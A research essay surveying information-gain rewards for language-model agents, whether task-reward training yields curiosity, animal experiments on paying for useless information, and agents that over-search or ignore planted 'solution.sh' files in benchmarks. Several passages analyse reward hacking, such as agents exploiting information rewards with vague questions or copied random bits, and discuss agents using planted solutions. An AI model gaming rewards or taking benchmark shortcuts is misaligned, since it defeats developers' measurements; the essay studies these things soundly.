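This reward is the change in the logarithmic score of the model's forecast of the answer. Facts that have no bearing on the answer, like the ledger, earn nothing. Misleading evidence earns a negative reward, whereas ordinary information gain rewards any change in belief. For example, if the left lever pays, a "right" hint earns −0.38 bits under this reward and +0.237 bits under information gain. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the average reward equals the model's expected information gain about the answer.

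This brings the reward closer to the value of information, but it still gives credit for evidence that makes the model more confident without changing its answer. It also includes no penalty for searching.

Wang and colleagues trained two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. These are the average scores on seven sets of questions, measured by the overlap in words with the correct answer:

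| Reward | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

They conclude that the information reward is not subject to reward hacking, since it works without a reward for the final answer. The result shows that the two rewards are closely aligned on these questions, but good average scores do not rule out exploits.

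Their normalization also changes the incentives. It subtracts the group's average gain per turn from every turn's reward, so when that average is positive, an attempt that takes more turns to gain the same information gets a lower total. Suppose two attempts each gain 2 nats, one in two turns and the other in four. The average is 2/3 per turn, so their totals become +2/3 and −2/3 before rescaling. *A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) identifies related distortions. It compares each turn only with the same-numbered turns of other attempts, and adjusts for how many turns remain. With these and other changes, average scores were about 1.7 points higher than with existing methods.

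*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) calculates the gain with a frozen copy of the model, so the reward does not drift as the model trains. The agent answers questions by choosing which documents to read. With GRPO, its score rose from 0.252 to 0.430 and then fell to 0, because every attempt broke the required format and received the same penalty. With the information reward, it reached 0.518. Total gain averaged 4.06 nats for attempts that led to correct answers and 2.10 for those that led to wrong answers in the correct format.

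Dou warns that easier questions might explain this difference, and suggests any reward that varied between attempts might have prevented the collapse. The experiment ran each method only once. It also used groups of only two attempts, which makes identical scores more likely.

*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) turns the same kind of reward into potential-based shaping. The potential is the log probability that an earlier copy of the model assigns to any correct answer. The method uses no discounting and sets the final potential to 0. If a search raises the probability of a correct answer from 1% to 50%, the search receives 3.9 nats and the final step receives the remaining 0.7. If the probability stays at 1%, the final step receives all 4.6 nats.

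The bonuses from any turn onward therefore depend only on what the agent knew before that turn. A perfect estimate of future reward would cancel them out, so they can help only by making an imperfect estimate easier to learn. On seven sets of questions, the 7-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer 41.7% of the time when trained with the bonus and 37.3% when trained the same way without it. For the smaller model, the figures were 33.6% and 30.2%.

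*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) uses a reward that is even closer to the value of information. After each search, a second model writes an answer from the evidence collected so far, and the searcher's reward is the change in the answer's score. If the score doesn't change, the reward is zero, even if the new evidence makes the model more confident.

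*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses gains in the likelihood of the answer to decide which partial searches to continue during training. This resembles Inq's use of information gain, except that the paper's method also trains the model to favor the more informative searches.

### Rewarding questions to users

Rewards based on the correct answer work only when the designer already knows that answer. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement for agents that have to find out what a user wants. After each reply from the user or a tool, it compares the probability of the agent's next action with the probability that action would have had if the reply had been "No information found." The rise in log probability is the reward for the turn that prompted the reply. On average, this reward measures how much information the reply carries about the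 agent's next action.

If the question is which lever pays, the rewards would average the following amounts, in bits except for the last column:

| Source | Information gain | Gain about the answer | Effect on the next action | Rise in task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.1 |
| 80% hint | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0 | 0 |
| Ledger | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

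InfoPO rewards information that changes the agent's action, whether or not the change is an improvement. An agent that copied random bits from the screen into its next message would earn 1 bit of reward for each bit copied.

Kong and colleagues prove that some of this information is necessary for success. An agent needs at least 2.25 bits to identify one of eight equally likely intentions 90% of the time, but having that much does not guarantee success.

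They therefore add the bonus to the task reward, and give the bonus less weight when the task reward distinguishes more clearly between attempts at the same task. The weight is highest when all the attempts at a task score the same, which happened in 31–76% of groups of attempts early in training, depending on the benchmark. This works like a decaying bonus that adjusts itself, but the bonus may not disappear, because its weight is also highest when every attempt succeeds.

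Averaged over three benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.455 when trained with both rewards, compared with 0.410 for the best other training method. With the information reward alone it scored 0.312, compared with 0.267 for the untrained model. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on that reward alone scored slightly below its untrained version. Wang and colleagues' information reward worked well by itself. Their tasks were different, but the contrast is what one would expect if tying the reward to the correct answer keeps it aligned with the task.

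An agent might exploit InfoPO's reward by asking vague questions that prompt long, irrelevant replies. Kong and colleagues checked for this in the 10% of turns with the highest information rewards. Questions about specific details the task required made up 58.8% of these turns, and generic open questions made up 12.4%. These shares partly reflect how often the agent asked each kind of question. But specific questions also earned higher rewards among replies of similar length, and the correlation between reply length and reward was only 0.157.

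When they gave the information reward a fixed weight instead, the agent asked generic questions much more often and its conversations grew longer.

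## Whether training on task reward alone makes information an end in itself

An agent may value information as an end in itself because a designer rewards it for learning. It might also come to do so after training on task reward alone. Training adjusts an agent until its behavior earns a high reward, and an agent that calculates the value of information for its task can behave exactly like one that values information as an end in itself.

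Unlike the task agent at the levers, the mixed agent also values each bit of information at 0.05. If the only source during training is the oracle, at a price of 0.05, both agents buy it and earn the same task reward. If the ledger is also available for free, the mixed agent reads it and still earns the same. Their task rewards differ only when information costs more than it is worth for the task, as when the mixed agent pays 0.2 for the ledger.

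If one training task in a thousand offers the ledger at 0.2, liking information lowers the average payoff by only 0.0002, so training does little to remove that liking. If every task includes this offer, the average loss is 0.2 and the liking is unlikely to last.

A test therefore has to look for cases where the two motives come apart. *Comparative curiosity*, a study of great apes and children, describes a strict definition that some researchers use for animals. An animal is curious only if:

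- it gives up reward for information;
- the information brings it no strategic benefit;
- it gives up more when there is more to learn.

According to the study, few situations meet this definition. An ape that tries an unfamiliar food, for instance, doesn't meet it, because the ape learns whether the food is worth eating. Such a strict definition is useful for AI because almost any goal gives an agent some reason to investigate.

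### Agents trained only on task reward

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether agents learn to explore without a bonus for exploring. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. The tasks were a three-armed bandit and Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent must find a goal without falling into a hole and earns more the sooner it arrives. Each bandit or grid stayed the same for a random number of episodes before a new one replaced it.

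They expected exploration to require tasks that repeat, a memory of earlier episodes, and training that gives an action credit for rewards in later episodes. To check, they weakened each of these in turn. A score of 0 means the agent did as well as random play, and 1 means it did as well as an agent that already knew the answer:

| Average episodes before the task changes | Thompson sampling, bandit | Trained agent, bandit | Trained agent, Frozen Lake |
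|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.07 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

With an average of 30 episodes per task, they also varied how much of the record the model could see:

| Memory, in tokens | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 256 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 128 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 32 | −0.05 | – |

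Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without repetition or memory, but their scores can't show this because they measure only reward. When the bandit changes after every episode, nothing the agent has learned helps in the next one, so even Thompson sampling scores about 0. An agent that forgets everything can't use what it learned either. In both cases, an agent that valued information for its own sake would keep exploring, but it would score the same as one that had stopped.

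The third condition, that training give weight to later episodes, mattered less than expected. Without it, the bandit agent did about as well as before, although it no longer had any reason to give up immediate reward for information it could use later. In Frozen Lake, however, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.41.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's estimates vary with small details of its record, so that choosing the highest estimate works like drawing a random sample from its beliefs. They call this pseudo-Thompson sampling. In repeated trials with different random records, the agent's choices varied widely at first and became more consistent as it gained experience. This fits their explanation but does not prove it. If they are right, an agent can explore effectively without calculating the value of information or valuing it for its own sake.

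Some agents in Frozen Lake found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring. We would expect this from an agent that does not value learning the map for its own sake, though Rentschler and Roberts mention these runs only in passing.

In an earlier paper, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained agents directly with Bayes-optimal ones. They trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, chosen because they could calculate the best possible behavior for each. In the bandits, the networks trained only on discounted reward and ended up earning almost exactly what the Bayes-optimal agent earned.

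Theory predicts that maximizing average reward over many training tasks produces the optimal policy for the corresponding Bayes-adaptive process, because that average approximates the average over a prior. The prediction holds only if the network can represent that policy and training finds it. Mikulik and colleagues warn that either condition may fail in more complex tasks.

They also compared what the agents keep in memory. They could accurately translate a network's internal states into those of the ideal agent, but the reverse translation was often less accurate. They think the networks store details that make no difference. After seeing two heads and a tail, for example, the ideal agent remembers only the totals, while a network may also remember the order.

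These results are some evidence against a strong preference for information for its own sake. Pulling an arm that has mostly failed gives information, but often loses more reward than the information is worth. A network with a strong preference for information would keep pulling that arm and earn less than the ideal agent. But Mikulik and colleagues compared behavior in the bandits only by the reward earned, so they could not detect a preference for information that can be gained without losing reward. Their tasks also included nothing like the ledger, which an agent could study without learning anything about the arms.

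Standard training on task reward tends to produce agents that are neutral toward uncertainty, but different training can produce a different attitude. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) reports that standard meta-training leads to agents that optimize only their average return and act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew the probabilities. A modified procedure produced agents that were sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge.

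A direct test would offer to sell a trained bandit agent a ledger of old coin flips, varying the price and the number of flips. An agent that paid more for ten flips than for two would meet the strict definition of curiosity, provided it knew that the flips were irrelevant. This condition is hard to arrange, because training an agent to recognize that the flips are irrelevant by having it pay for them and gain nothing would also teach it not to pay. The agent would have to learn that they are irrelevant from free samples or work it out for itself.

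### Why a limited learner may do better with a drive

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto gave a general argument for built-in drives in their 2009 paper *Where Do Rewards Come From?* Suppose that *F* measures what a designer wants, or how well an animal reproduces. For a given learner and a given range of worlds *M*, the best reward is the one that leads the learner to the highest average *F*:

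$$r^* = \arg\max_r\; \mathbb{E}_M\big[F(\text{the learner's life in } M \text{ when its reward is } r)\big]$$

If the learner plans perfectly and has the right prior, no other reward will lead it to score higher on *F* than *F* itself does. A limited learner may score higher on *F* when it pursues a different reward.

In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, an animal's success depended only on how much it ate, and it had to open boxes to get food. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life, so an animal rewarded only for eating had no reason to practice opening them. The best reward function they found also rewarded the animal for opening boxes, so it already knew how to open them when the food arrived.

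The same information bonus helps the naive caterpillar, another limited learner, when it is patient and makes it worse off when it is impatient. The best drive therefore depends on the learner's circumstances as well as its limits.

The argument is about which reward to give a learner. It does not imply that an agent trained on *F* alone will develop its own drive for information, but it suggests how this could happen. A network with too little capacity to plan through everything it might learn could instead acquire a shortcut, such as adding a little to the value of any action whose result it is unsure of. The shortcut works well in training if most of the uncertainty there concerns the payoff. An agent that relied on it elsewhere might pay for the ledger, and to an observer the shortcut would look very much like a liking for information.

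### People and monkeys that pay for useless news

Evolution selects for reproduction, yet it seems to have given people and some other animals a drive to seek information for its own sake. The best evidence comes from experiments in which they can give up some reward to learn a result early but cannot use what they learn.

In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 565 people chose between pairs of offers. Each offer showed four stacks of coins, and the person would win one of the four at random. The offer's color indicated whether a cue would reveal the winning stack in advance. The instructions made clear that participants could not use the cue to change the result.

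People chose the informative offer 69% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up 1 cent for the information, or 17% of the mean expected reward. Four monkeys did a similar task for juice, and one that the researchers describe in detail gave up 16%. All four monkeys gave up more juice for information when the outcome was more uncertain. People also gave up more on average when the outcome was more uncertain, but the effect was positive and statistically significant in only 12% of individuals.

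This experiment meets all three parts of the strict definition, but one result does not fit a simple reward for bits. People gave up 1.06 cents for a cue about an uncertain outcome, but they also gave up 0.72 cents for a cue that contained no information because they already knew the outcome. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted an extra signal or confirmation that the money was coming. Some people might also have believed that the informative color paid better. However, those who understood what the colors meant, according to a questionnaire afterward, still tended to pay more for information when the outcome was more uncertain.

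The researchers also recorded from neurons in the lateral habenula, a brain region, in two of the monkeys. Many of these neurons responded to the combined value of the information and the juice. A weak electric current in this area shifted the monkeys' choices as if the offer had lost value. The monkeys' brains apparently combine the values of information and juice into one, much as a designer does by adding a bonus for information to a task reward.

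Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, used a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing, with even odds. Participants watched five cards turn over one at a time while they waited for the result. They could choose uninformative cards or pay 0 to 5 cents, taken from any winnings, for cards that revealed the result. In two experiments with 40 people each, participants gave up about 2.8% of their available winnings for the informative cards.

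Bennett and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of staying uncertain. In the first experiment, a model with a penalty for each moment of uncertainty described the choices of 37 of the 40 people better than a model that maximized reward alone. In the second, people were less willing to choose the informative cards when they turned over more slowly, even though they revealed just as much in the end.

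Disliking uncertainty is different from liking information. Someone who only disliked uncertainty would have no reason to raise a new question just to answer it, and might prefer never to hear about the lottery. *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* (Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that monkeys want more than relief from uncertainty. In a game that gave no reward, macaques could press either of two buttons to make a puppet appear, and one button made its position less predictable. When the monkeys could perceive the difference, their choices shifted toward moderate uncertainty.

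Another explanation is that a signal that often comes before a reward becomes pleasant in itself, so an animal may be seeking good news. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* attributes monkeys' search for such signals partly to this and partly to a wish to reduce uncertainty. The researchers also considered whether the monkeys wrongly thought they had to find the signal to get their reward. The monkeys' licking suggests they did not, because it began just before the reward was due, no matter when they had seen the signal.

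In an experiment reported by the University of Rochester, monkeys chose to learn a gamble's result immediately even when this reduced their winnings by up to 25%. In *When knowledge hurts*, people accepted even a high level of pain in nearly half of the trials to learn a coin-flip lottery's result early. More anxious people may have been more willing to do so, especially when the pain was mild.

Some researchers who study animals call these experiments "suboptimal choice" tasks, according to the review *To know or not to know?* (2024). The choices are suboptimal in the laboratory, but in the wild an animal can often act on early news about food. Evolution would then have had little opportunity to distinguish animals that simply like such news from animals that calculate its value. Similarly, training at the levers cannot distinguish the two agents if the ledger is never for sale.

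### Calculating instead of being curious

The animal evidence shows that selection for one thing can produce a lasting drive toward another, but not that every capable mind needs the drive. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would most likely decide what to investigate by estimating the value of information, without needing curiosity. This builds on Soares's earlier essay, which argued that useful investigation does not require curiosity as a final goal.

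A mind can calculate the value of information for a whole kind of investigation, even when it can't foresee the particular discoveries. This answers the objection that curiosity may lead to finds no calculation would have predicted, such as treasure buried under an odd patch of dirt. According to the supplement, people already have a sense of which oddities are worth checking. A strange squawk from the bathroom is worth investigating, and so is a discolored patch of ground if checking it takes little effort. A mind could study past cases in which useless-seeming information proved valuable, estimate how often this happens, and set aside some time for similar investigations.

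Such a mind could also correct its estimates faster than evolution corrects a drive. According to the supplement, people long found stories about Thor a satisfying explanation of lightning, and students are often bored by the far more useful mathematical explanation.

A mind that already makes these estimates would gain nothing from also loving discovery. The supplement compares adding that love to taking a pill that makes opening car doors delightful. People open car doors to get somewhere, and a person who loved opening them might keep doing it instead of going anywhere.

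Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI that starts with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. An AI that regards its curiosity as a rough tool for reaching other goals has a reason to do this. But an AI that values information for its own sake would judge the replacement by its current goals, as in Everitt and colleagues' analysis of self-modification, so it would see the change as a loss. It might improve its methods of learning while still wanting to learn things that don't serve its other goals.

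According to the supplement, language models may come to value instrumental strategies as ends in themselves, as people did, and an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own instincts about information. The supplement rates pure calculation of information's value as the most likely result for a superintelligence, but states with more confidence that no AI will end up with exactly human curiosity.

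*AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, which presents the argument of the first commenter on Soares's essay, lists conditions for curiosity to emerge. The environment must contain new things to learn, but must not change so fast that learning is useless. The agent must be able to use and remember what it learns, and must live long enough for the benefits to make up for the effort of learning. Repetition and memory are also on Rentschler and Roberts's list, and both lists describe when seeking information is worth the effort.

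Many AI systems can avoid these conditions. A robot can receive a copy of a trained network instead of learning through play as a kitten does, and a fleet of robots can pool its experience. Each robot might even act on a single fixed hypothesis until it succeeds or breaks, while the shared network learns from all of them. The fleet would then explore well without any individual robot being curious.

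### A drive that is needed only at first

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how an AI modeled on the human brain might behave, thinks such an AI would need a curiosity drive early in training. A capable AI trying to invent a better solar cell can look for surprises because experience has taught it that this helps. An AI that knows nothing about the world or itself has no such experience, so something has to push it to investigate before it can learn that investigating is useful. Byrnes thinks developers could probably turn the drive off later.

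Curiosity alone might not be enough even at first. Byrnes imagines an AI that spends forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignores people and technology. Human newborns seem innately inclined to pay attention to faces and speech, and he expects an AI to need something similar.

Byrnes also thinks that evolution is a poor guide to where an AI's drives will come from. He says evolution searched over reward functions as well as ways of learning, and a similar search over AI designs would probably find a reward for curiosity too. But he expects developers to write that reward themselves instead, because it makes training work. If so, the first powerful systems will not be trained on task reward alone.

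One reader objected that an AI without curiosity would fail to update its decisions when its situation changed. Byrnes replied that a chess program does not need a separate drive to protect its queen. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, could learn from experience when losing the queen is bad, and a sufficiently capable AI could likewise notice when it was investigating too little. Another reader asked whether developers could avoid the problem by starting with an already trained model. Byrnes said he had described a similar plan. A model that has learned from human writing starts with the results of much human curiosity.

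An agent needs informative experience early in training, but it does not always need a drive to seek it. Rentschler and Roberts trained their agents on records of random play, so the agents never had to find their own training data. This worked for a three-armed bandit and a small grid, but random exploration almost never succeeded in the harder tasks used to test VIME. Byrnes's argument is therefore strongest where rewards are rare, random actions seldom find them, and nobody has already collected useful data.

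An agent may also stay curious after its curiosity reward is turned off. Suppose a designer trains the mixed agent with a bonus of 0.05 per bit, then continues training on the task reward alone. If reading the ledger doesn't reduce the reward in this second stage, nothing in the training will stop the agent from reading it. If each reading does reduce the reward, training can gradually remove the habit. To remove the drive, a designer would therefore have to keep offering useless information that reduces the agent's reward when read.

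## Information seeking in language model agents

A language model agent calls tools, such as a web search or a command line, and reads the results. Each call provides information but takes time and costs money. Developers usually reward these agents for the final result, although some add the per-turn information rewards described earlier. In experiments from 2026, such agents kept searching for answers that did not exist. They also failed to open files that contained the complete solution to their task.

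### Searching when it cannot help

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) studies needless searching using 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions are about the unknown future, some rest on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some omit a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). The researchers matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar wording and length, then tested nine models with and without a search tool. A model handled an unanswerable question correctly if it declined to answer directly or pointed out the problem.

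With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes an agent that updates by Bayes' rule. Only 13–22% of the documents the models retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the question had no answer, and a Bayesian agent would allow for how seldom documents mention this.

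Xie and colleagues measure cost in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write:

$$\text{Tokens per correct response} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question *q*, the model writes *g* tokens, reads *x* tokens and makes *s* searches. The weights reflect typical commercial prices. Search doubled the average cost, from 382 to 765. Raising the limit on searches for OpenAI's o4-mini brought little benefit after the first few:

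| Searches allowed | Correct responses | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 9 | 60.8% | 7,490 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models and deep-research systems over-search more than other models. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the tokens it used per correct response, from 517 to 1,492, while its overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The deep-research version of o4-mini used 38,900 tokens per correct response, 221 times as many as the simpler GPT-4o-mini without search. But this measure includes the tokens a model writes while reasoning, so more reasoning would raise it even if the number of searches stayed the same.

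In a direct count of searches, however, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.83 searches on questions it got right, when 0.47 would have been enough. The reasoning model o4-mini averaged 0.41 when 0.25 would have been enough, a smaller excess in both absolute and percentage terms. Across six models, the excess was about 70%.

Even that figure is hard to interpret, because the researchers worked out in hindsight how early each model could have stopped. A search that only confirms a correct answer counts as wasted. By this standard, an agent that consulted the oracle before every pull of a lever would search 900% more than necessary, even though consulting the oracle is the best policy at any price below 0.1.

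### Choosing the wrong searches

Needless tool calls also occur in newer models. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had seven models describe 500 people, places and other things that came up in real chats. These are the scores of four models, with the share of questions on which they searched:

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
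|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 searched almost as often as the hindsight policy but gained nothing, because it searched on the wrong questions. The last column overstates what any agent could achieve, since it reports the better of two results, chosen after both are known. When Wu and colleagues limited the number of calls, models often exceeded the limit, and information about costs sometimes made their choices worse.

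Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *SearchHorizonBench*, show how hard it is to choose between answering and searching further. They saved agents at points where both options were open, then ran each continuation several times. Searching raised the chance of a correct answer by 5.7 percentage points on average, but the benefit varied between questions with a standard deviation of 21 points. A language model's forecasts of the benefit for each question, made with its reasoning switched off, were less accurate than assuming the average every time. Statistical corrections fitted to past results explained less than 2% of the variation.

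Whether search is worthwhile depends on the price of tokens relative to the value of a correct answer. In one set of 400 questions, allowing search raised the success rate from 69.4% to 73.6% and average use from 1,069 tokens to 6,829. If a thousand tokens cost 0.005 of the value of a correct answer, the extra tokens cost 0.029 per question, which is less than the 0.042 gained from the higher success rate. At twice that price, the extra tokens cost more than the gain is worth.

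### Ignoring a complete solution

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested the opposite failure by planting complete solutions in three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (real software bugs), they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps), they added a command described as giving the complete solution to the task. They counted an agent as using a solution if any of its commands referred to it, even just to read it.

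| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The ranges cover gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and fine-tuned versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning. All three models date from 2025, so newer agents may behave differently.

Opening the file with the planted solution would have been valuable. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b solved 44.5% of tasks without a planted solution, 55.9% with one, and 81.7% when it was also instructed to find the file and run it.

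How often the agent used the planted solution depended heavily on its tools and settings. With only a command line, gpt-oss-120b used it in 16–17% of its SWE-Bench runs, depending on the surrounding software. Adding a dedicated file editor reduced the rate to 8–11%, although the agent solved more tasks. On Terminal-Bench, increasing its reasoning effort from low to high raised the rate from 11% to 37%. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every effort level.

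Narrow training further reduced the use of planted solutions. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld's own tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks. When tested on AppWorld with planted solutions, the narrow version solved more tasks at the first attempt (44% compared with 35%). But it was less likely to use the solution at least once in ten attempts (27% compared with 42%), and it solved slightly fewer tasks within ten attempts.

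### Which explanation fits

An agent that valued information for its own sake might search for answers to unanswerable questions, but it would also have a reason to open an unfamiliar file. Some models ignored the planted solutions, which is evidence that they lack a strong, general liking for information. It is equally strong evidence that they calculated the information's value for the task poorly, since reading the file took one command and could nearly double the success rate.

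Agents may also ignore the file because they are reluctant to cheat. Engländer and colleagues had a language model read the agents' reasoning in runs where the agents saw the solution but did not use it. No agent suspected a trap, according to this analysis, and agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 5% of the runs. In 50–99.6% of the runs, depending on the model and benchmark, the reasoning never mentioned the solution. An agent might have a reason it does not write down, but renaming the file "README.md" left the rate of use on Terminal-Bench at about 37%, which counts against an aversion to files labeled as solutions.

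Trained habit explains more of the evidence. Mistral never searched and Llama always did, although search would have helped each of them on about half the questions. The effects of the file editor and of narrow training also suggest that agents follow familiar routines. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found that tool use rose by 65% as they trained a model by rewarding only correct answers. When they also rewarded efficiency, tool calls fell by 67% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 61% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy.

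That result shows that training a model without a penalty for searching contributes to overuse. It does not show why the model made the extra calls, since a penalty can weaken a preference for information as well as a habit of searching.

Models also use tools unnecessarily partly because they misjudge how much the tools will help. Zeng and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used tools about as often on grade-school math problems it could usually solve unaided (0.86 times per problem) as on those it usually could not (0.88). Training a 32-billion-parameter model to rely on what it already knew cut its tool use by 83% and slightly improved its accuracy.

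Part of the problem may be that models do not act on what they can detect. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on models' internal activations, and for most models these predicted the need for help more accurately than the model's own reports did. Predicting whether a tool would help was much harder. Telling models to use fewer tools is a crude remedy because it also suppresses calls on hard tasks that need them (*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, 2026). In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the agent weigh the expected benefit of asking the user a question against the burden of interrupting them. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four kinds of task.

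Habit and poor estimates together explain the needless searches and the unopened files. The agents could also have a weak preference for information itself, but none of these experiments would detect it.

### Why sampling more is not curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that an agent learns nothing about its environment by generating many answers or making each one more random. They therefore disagree with researchers who describe an agent as curious when it produces more varied outputs. In Blackwell's terms, the extra answers are a garbling of information the model already has, so they would be worthless to an ideal reasoner.

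Writing a second answer can help a limited reasoner judge how reliable its first one is. Ning and colleagues tested a rule under which the agent writes two independent answers and searches only if they disagree. Compared with always searching, this saved 1,241 tokens per question, even after counting the tokens used for the two answers, but success fell by 1.9 percentage points. Their main penalty for token use was 0.5 percentage points per thousand tokens, so the saving offset only 0.6 points of that loss.

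Amayuelas and colleagues reserve the word "curious" for an agent that:

- predicts how its environment will respond to its actions;
- improves those predictions from what it observes;
- chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions;
- keeps the improvement after the original observations have left its context.

Open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to choose what to investigate. The third requirement excludes any agent driven entirely by task reward, such as the Bayes-optimal caterpillar, even if it explores well. The fourth is more about memory than motivation, since an agent could care about learning for its own sake and fail this requirement only because it forgets.

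One objection is that language models already learn from observations in their context. Amayuelas and colleagues agree that such learning can satisfy the first two requirements, but argue that it does not by itself make an agent act in order to learn. When nobody can inspect the relevant computation, they conclude only that curiosity has not been demonstrated.

They propose testing the third requirement by checking whether an agent prefers the more informative of two actions with similar task value, and whether that preference disappears when researchers remove the curiosity signal. The second check works only if the agent was built with a separate curiosity signal, which a model trained on final answers may not have.

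### A test using prices

Prices offer another way to separate the motives. The bandit test proposed earlier, which varies the price and length of a useless ledger, needs two additions for language model agents: a change in the stakes and a source whose answer the agent already knows. The highest price an agent will pay for a source can then be written as

$$\text{Highest price} = k\,S\,v + b\cdot IG + h$$

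Here *S* is the prize, *v* is the source's value for the task when the prize is 1, and *IG* is the expected information gain in bits. An ideal task agent has *k* = 1 and *b* = *h* = 0. A positive *b* is a liking for information, and a positive *h* is a habit of consulting sources whatever they contain. With the agent again 90% sure of the left lever, the predictions are:

| Offer | Task reward only | Plus a liking of 0.05 per bit | Plus a habit worth 0.05 per source |
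|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, prize of 1 | 0.10 | 0.123 | 0.15 |
| Oracle, prize of 10 | 1.00 | 1.023 | 1.05 |
| Ledger of two flips | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Ledger of ten flips | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Ledger of ten flips, contents already stated | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

If purchases of both unread ledgers fall to zero at a price of 0.01, any liking for information must be worth less than about 0.001 per bit in that setting. If purchases continue but stop once the experimenter states the contents, the agent was paying for the information. If they continue even after that, habit is the better explanation, provided the agent trusts the statement. This last control matters because people in the coin experiment described earlier gave up money even for a cue about an outcome they already knew.

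Poor estimates would show up as erratic prices for the oracle, or prices that did not rise in proportion to the prize. The experimenter must also check that the agent takes the price into account. An agent that would buy the oracle for 0.5 when the prize is 1 may be ignoring the cost, and if so, the experimenter can infer little from its purchase of the ledger. To test for reluctance to use planted answers, the experimenter could vary whether the user explicitly permits the agent to read them.

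In one task from *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), one of a set of boxes contains a prize, and the agent knows each box's probability of being the right one. It can guess immediately or check boxes first, but every check multiplies its final reward by a factor γ. With two boxes, checking gives a higher expected reward exactly when the agent's confidence in the likelier box is below γ, so an agent that is 90% sure should check if γ is 0.95 and guess if γ is 0.85.

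They report that even Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, can follow the optimal policy. Their rule of checking whenever no box's probability exceeds γ is not always optimal with more than two boxes. For example, if the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25% and γ is 0.6, guessing at once is worth 0.5 and following the rule is worth 0.48.

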